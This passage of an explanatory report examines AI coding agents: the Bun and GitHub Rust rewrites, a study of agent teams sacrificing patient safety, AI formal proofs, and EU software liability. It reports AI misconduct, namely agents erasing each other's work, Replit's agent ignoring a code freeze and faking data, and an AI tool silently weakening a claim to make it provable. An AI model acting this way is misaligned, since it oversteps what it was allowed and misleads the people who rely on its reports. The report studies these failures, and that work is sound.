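| Amazon's retail site, March 2026 (the others) | None, according to Amazon | Unknown | Separate operational problems, according to Amazon |

Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon attributed the six-hour outage to a faulty code deployment. Companies made such mistakes long before AI. Amazon had been pressing its engineers to use AI and had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October. Both could have encouraged haste, but they are only circumstantial evidence of what caused these outages.

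### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers have to release memory themselves, and the team kept having to fix leaks and crashes. Rust prevents many of these mistakes automatically. In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, and that the AI cost about $165,000.

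Sumner first discussed the translation with Claude for about three hours, which produced a guide to translating each common pattern. He tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One agent translated each file, and two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

The first full run went wrong within about two minutes. Dozens of agents shared one copy of the project, and some ran commands that set aside or erased the others' unfinished work. Sumner had the process changed to forbid those commands, and divided the agents among four copies. At the peak, about 64 agents were working.

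Bun's existing tests could be used to check the new version because they are written in TypeScript and could run unchanged against either version. They made almost 1.4 million checks on Linux alone. Jarred Sumner merged the new version only after it had passed on all six platforms. He reports that no tests were skipped or deleted, though he said in an online discussion that the merge had changed 28 test files, mostly by adding tests.

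He also read much of the code himself, with the old and new versions side by side, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. But the merge added about a million lines, far more than one person could read closely in 11 days.

### Faults that emerged later

By 8 July, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the rewrite introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the agents had copied a check that also updated some data. Zig always ran the update, but Rust leaves that type of check out of release builds, so the update disappeared too. The fault didn't appear in debug builds.

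Another fault began when an agent took a shortcut and left a temporary value in the code, with a note to replace it in a later phase. Nobody replaced it, and the number of long file names that Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that limit and crashed.

Nineteen faults is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original program, which is impressive for a rewrite of this size. But the count covers only eight weeks, and Bun's new version was still in preview. More faults may have appeared after a wider release.

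The Rust version also fixed 128 bugs in the Zig version. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Some of these gains came from further work after the translation. Bun may also have had an unusual number of faults to fix. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, recalls in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Sumner moved fast when he first used Zig, with mediocre engineering results. Kelley has an interest in defending the language, but Sumner himself says that its other users didn't have Bun's problems.

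After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began testing Bun's parsers continuously with generated inputs. Anthropic, which owns Bun and employs Sumner, had put the new version into Claude Code by 17 June, about five weeks after the merge. Willison found the unreleased version on his computer. Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed" the change, but Claude Code's users were helping to test it before Bun's general release.

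### GitHub's slower approach

GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), it moved the code over gradually in 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. This approach required temporary code to connect the old and new parts, which Sumner had avoided by replacing everything at once.

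GitHub promoted the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers that true only in a narrow sense. Stephen Toub led the project, but colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other software. The AI cost about $120,000.

Nobody read all the new code. If it all arrived in those 128 pull requests, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, about a hundred times the size of the median pull request at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output. With changes that large, human reviewers have to concentrate on the riskiest parts and rely on tests for the rest.

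Both projects had a working program to copy, so the agents didn't have to work out what the software should do. If the old and new versions behaved differently, one of them was probably wrong. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who required byte-for-byte identical output from the old and new versions in a smaller port of about 25,000 lines, and who reported no regressions. He also chose what to translate and in what order, and he steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts.

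A new feature usually has no such reference. The online shop had no earlier order page that could have revealed that the new one showed customers each other's addresses. A faithful translation would also preserve any security hole already in the original. These rewrites are therefore strong evidence that agents can do large amounts of well-specified work, but weaker evidence that they can build features whose requirements nobody has fully worked out.

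The two projects also gained speed while keeping expert supervision. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents. Sumner says his team's realistic alternative was to keep fixing the old bugs forever. AI can therefore make it worthwhile to fix technical debt that a team would otherwise never have addressed.

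### No rates from case reports

Incidents like these don't show how often agents cause harm. If people ran 10 million agent sessions a month and one in a million destroyed live data, there would be ten cases a month, enough for regular headlines. At ten times that rate there would be a hundred cases, but journalists might still cover only ten.

Incident databases have the same problem and can also get facts wrong. The OECD AI incident monitor's entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) mentions "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated.

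Success stories are also a selective sample. A company whose agents stop halfway through a rewrite has little reason to publish that, and Anthropic and GitHub both sell the agents they used.

Microsoft reported on all 878 pull requests that GitHub's autonomous agent had submitted to the core of Microsoft's .NET software over ten months. The team had merged 535 of them, or 61%. This merge rate doesn't measure how often the agent's changes caused harm. A fair comparison of harm would need agents and people with similar tasks and permissions.

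### Why teams of agents check less

Researchers can measure rates in experiments by running the same task many times. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team used the same Anthropic model.

In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000, and sending a patient home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis.

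The agents could not both stay within the budget and catch 95% of the sepsis cases. The budget covered treatment for at most 14 patients, so a program that kept to it would miss at least half of the cases. To catch 95%, a program had to treat at least 27 patients, which raised the average cost to at least $1,445.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. It was 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 1 point lower with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a model that is safe alone will be safe in a team.

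Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Each coder had one part of the program, and nobody was assigned to make sure the whole program was safe. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm once they had found it. Staying within an assigned task is still often sensible, since an agent that freely changes other people's work can cause trouble of its own.

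After the researchers accounted for whether a team had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the average gap on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4. This is a correlation, and it relies on another AI model's judgements of these behaviours from transcripts. The explanation was much weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

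Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The specification alone did little to increase testing but seemed to make the agents' decisions more cautious.

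Sumner's reviewing agents succeeded under different conditions from the teams whose mutual review failed. His reviewers had the old program's behaviour as a standard, the tests ran the complete program, and Sumner himself was responsible for the result. Srinivasan and colleagues' teams had to decide for themselves how much safety to trade for savings. The study covers only Claude models, and even the combined remedy didn't always close the gap with a single agent. On the news task, teams using Opus 4.6 still scored 8 points lower.

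## Safeguards, liability and the cost of caution

A team with a deadline tends to drop any precaution that costs the team more than it saves them. Teams are more likely to keep a precaution if it becomes cheaper, or if they have to pay for more of the damage when they skip it. AI tools have made some kinds of checking far cheaper, and two new European laws put more of the cost of faults on the companies that sell software.

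### Written instructions for agents

One easy safeguard is to add a text file to the project with instructions for agents, such as to run the style checker before finishing. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined whether such files help, using the open-source projects from the earlier study of autonomous agents, which three of them had worked on. They divided the projects by whether anyone had committed instructions or settings for AI tools by November 2025, then estimated the effect of adopting agents for each group. The table covers projects with no trace of an earlier AI code editor.

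| Average change after adopting agents | No committed instructions | Committed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |

Complexity rose half as much in projects with instruction files as in those without, but the difference could be due to chance. If the files had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear nearly one time in five, based on the published standard errors and treating the two estimates as independent. For warnings, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about two times in five.

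Careful teams may also be more likely to write such files. Projects with instructions were more established, with a median of 174 stars and 389 pull requests, compared with 55 and 87 for the others. Their maintainers may have reviewed changes more strictly or used better AI models. Timing also complicates the comparison, because only 3.8% of the projects with instructions in this group had written any before the month they adopted agents. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that some teams wrote rules because their code was already getting worse, which would make the files look less useful than they are. The opposite bias is also possible, and they present the results as a hypothesis to test.

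A few pages of instructions take an afternoon to write, so they are worth trying even on this evidence. But they are a weak defence against pressure, since complexity still rose 27% in projects that had them. An agent can also ignore an instruction that nothing enforces, as Replit's agent did when it ignored Lemkin's code freeze. Teams neglect instruction files too. In a separate sample of company repositories, developers never changed 74% of them after the first commit.

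### What automated reviewers catch and miss

AI already reviews most pull requests at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output. AI has quickly become better at finding known kinds of flaws. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

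Logic bugs are harder to find because the software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, often without crashing or doing anything else that an automated tool would notice. The online shop's order page is an example, because nobody had written down that customers may see only their own orders. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways to look for such bugs with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. AI reviewers can therefore look for more than crashes, but they still miss bugs. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked and that engineers working on the Monad blockchain found by trying to prove the code correct. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often AI reviewers fail.

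Someone also has to check which of an AI's reports are right. In six months, Anthropic's models flagged more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in important software, but people checked only about 6,000. At that pace, the remaining 23,000 would take nearly two more years. Even correct reports create work for a project's maintainers, as *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) acknowledges about Google's own bug-finding service. Google responds by supplying patches automatically, but maintainers still need to check them because a wrong patch can pass every automatic check, as Team Atlanta found.

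### Staged releases and quick rollback

A team can also limit the damage from faults it misses. Suppose the shop serves 5,000 customers an hour, and an update breaks the checkout. If everyone gets the update at once, and the team takes an hour to notice and three more to write a fix, 20,000 customers can't pay. If only 1% of customers get the update first, and the team still takes an hour to notice but can restore the old version in five minutes, about 54 can't pay. Even if the team takes four hours to notice because the group is so small, about 200 can't pay.

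This costs little once the system is in place, and it doesn't depend on a reviewer having time. DORA's surveys support the general approach. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite DORA's finding that practices such as monitoring and continuous integration (automatically building and testing each change) predict stability better than the choice of tool does. This is a correlation, and companies that follow these practices probably do many other things right.

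But a staged release works only if the first customers reveal the fault. Nobody would complain about the leaky order page, so the shop would extend it to everyone on schedule, and restoring the old version later wouldn't make the leaked addresses private again. Staged release therefore works best against visible faults, where pressure should do the least harm anyway.

### Cheaper proofs

A test tries some of the inputs a program might receive, while a mathematical proof can cover all of them. Even a 16-byte file has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible contents, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. A proof shows from the program's instructions what it will do with any input, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step.

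*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that language models are well suited to writing proofs because a made-up step does no harm, since the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. A reviewer hurried by a manager may approve code unread, but the checker rejects a bad proof regardless of deadlines.

Cost used to be the obstacle to proving software correct. The best-known example of software with such a proof is seL4, an operating system core with 8,700 lines of code. The proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about half a working day per line of code, which hardly any commercial project could justify.

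Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. It turned each test into a precise statement about the compiled program, then wrote a proof for the proof checker Rocq to verify. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

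The proofs run to about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as for seL4. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in libexpat that lets a crafted input overwrite memory. These figures come from OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

| | What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
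|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Any input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Ways of using the library | 239 specific entry points | All other uses |
| Faults | Crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks | Wrong answers, and right answers shown to the wrong person |
| Computer | A model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, running one thread | Several threads at once, code loaded while the program runs, hardware faults |

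The comparison with seL4 therefore makes the newer project look more impressive than it is. The seL4 proof established that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, a much stronger guarantee than not crashing. Still, memory errors are a major source of security holes, and ruling them out for this many libraries in weeks means that this kind of caution now takes much less time.

### A proof of the wrong thing

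A proof of this kind would not have caught the leaky order page, because the page never crashes. To catch the leak, someone would first have to state the rule that customers may see only their own orders, and a developer who thought of that rule could also have written a test for it.

Stating a rule fully is often harder than it looks. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* quotes a theorem that a compression library can compress and then decompress any data under a gigabyte and return the original. This is a strong guarantee for honest users, but it doesn't cover a damaged file that the library never compressed, which is what an attacker would send.

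AI can write the rules as well as the proofs, but it is less reliable at writing rules, and a proof checker can't check whether a rule is the right one. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects examples of AI getting rules wrong. When leading models wrote formal descriptions of real systems, nearly all the descriptions were grammatically valid, but they scored only about 46% for agreement with the actual code. In another test, an AI tool had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool silently added a requirement that x be a whole number. Because no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the altered claim had no counterexamples and could be proved.

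Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if experts are needed, but their examples are convincing. The examples also suggest how pressure could weaken what gets proved. If a manager wants every component labelled "verified" by Friday, the quickest way is to prove weaker properties, and the components will still get the same label.

### How liability moves a release date

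The other way to protect caution is to make sellers pay for the harm. Suppose a firm has finished a program, and users will lose €800,000 to its faults if it ships today. Each week of testing halves those losses but costs the firm €60,000 in delayed sales. If the firm bears a share *s* of users' losses, another week of testing is worthwhile when

*s* × (fall in users' losses) > €60,000.

The table shows the firm's total cost, in thousands of euros.

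| Weeks of testing | Users' losses | Firm's cost if it bears 10% of them | Firm's cost if it bears all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | **80** | 800 |
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 460 |
| 2 | 200 | 140 | 320 |
| 3 | 100 | 190 | **280** |
| 4 | 50 | 245 | 290 |

A firm ships at once if it bears a tenth of the losses and tests for three weeks if it bears all of them. Anderson's comparison of cash-machine fraud suggests that real companies respond this way, since banks were more careful where they had to prove a customer wrong.

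Full liability can also make a firm delay too long. Suppose users lose €100,000 for every week they wait, and the firm bears none of that loss. The firm would still release after three weeks, although two would be best for the firm and its users combined. But paying for defects does not always delay a release. In *Patching the Cloud*, the vendor that bore more of the cost of defects released earlier.

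Cheaper testing can have a similar effect without any change in the law. If AI cut a week of testing to one working day, each round would cost €12,000. The firm that bears only 10% of users' losses would then run two rounds before shipping, and those losses would fall from €800,000 to €200,000.

### Product liability in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a company that sells a defective app will owe compensation even if nobody can show that it was careless, just as a kettle manufacturer does. The company can also be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update, as long as it still controls the software.

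A directive takes effect through national laws, and some of these are late. As of 4 December, Austria's government had not submitted its bill to parliament. Until a country passes its law, people there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company.

The directive covers only some kinds of harm. Consumers can claim for lost data (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). But a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people, not for money the agent loses (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). A shop couldn't use the directive to recover a day's sales after a faulty update to its checkout program. A person couldn't claim for a leaked address alone either, because the directive leaves privacy to other laws, such as the EU's data-protection rules. The directive should therefore make companies more careful about physical injury and destroyed data, but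 it does little about much of the hidden harm that productivity pressure is likely to cause.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for such rules again in October 2026, and that the centre-right Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the AI Act regulates AI systems, and an ordinary online shop doesn't become one because an agent wrote its code. The product liability rules cover software whether a person or an agent wrote it.

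### Security duties in Europe

The Cyber Resilience Act, which takes effect in stages, regulates the security of digital products before anyone sues. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines.

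| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the company learns of the problem |
| Full notification | 72 hours |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month |

These duties make it harder to keep quiet about an attack, but they don't set a deadline for the repair, because the 14 days begin only once a remedy exists. Most of the act's other duties, including secure design and security updates, begin on 11 December 2027. These later duties matter more for pressure to ship because they apply to flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

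### The United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. They often reject product liability claims when the only loss is money, and software licences usually limit what the seller owes. In its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* of March 2023, the Biden administration proposed a law that would stop vendors from disclaiming all liability by contract and would protect those who followed secure practices. Congress did not pass such a law before that administration left office. American companies that sell software to European consumers still have to follow the European rules.

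### Objections to making sellers pay

Many compliance costs are the same for a small company as for a large one. Spending €20,000 on legal advice and records adds €2 per customer for a company with 10,000 customers and €200 for one with 100. Januschewsky, who builds his own apps with Claude Code, thinks the new liability rules matter more than the AI Act for small firms that write software. AI makes it easy for one person to publish an app, so more sellers are likely to be in his position. Liability may also deter the smallest sellers least, since someone with €20,000 in assets can't pay €2 million in damages. Compulsory insurance would help, but it would raise costs further.

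Volunteers who maintain open-source libraries earn nothing from the companies that use their code. Both European laws exempt free software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds a free library into its product is responsible for the whole product, so the cost falls on the party that earns the money. The company might pay for the library's upkeep, or it might run an AI scanner over the code and send the volunteers hundreds of reports. Scanning is cheaper, and maintainers are already struggling with the reports they get.

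The third objection is that fear of liability could slow repairs. A company that may have to pay for a faulty update has a reason to test it longer while its users remain exposed. The maintainers of Log4j were right to release their first fix quickly even though it was incomplete. The directive reduces this problem by also making companies liable for failing to supply security updates, so waiting carries a risk too. Much will depend on how courts treat a company that rushed out an imperfect fix during an attack. If they judge it as harshly as a company that shipped a careless new feature, lawyers will advise companies to hold back fixes when users need them most urgently.
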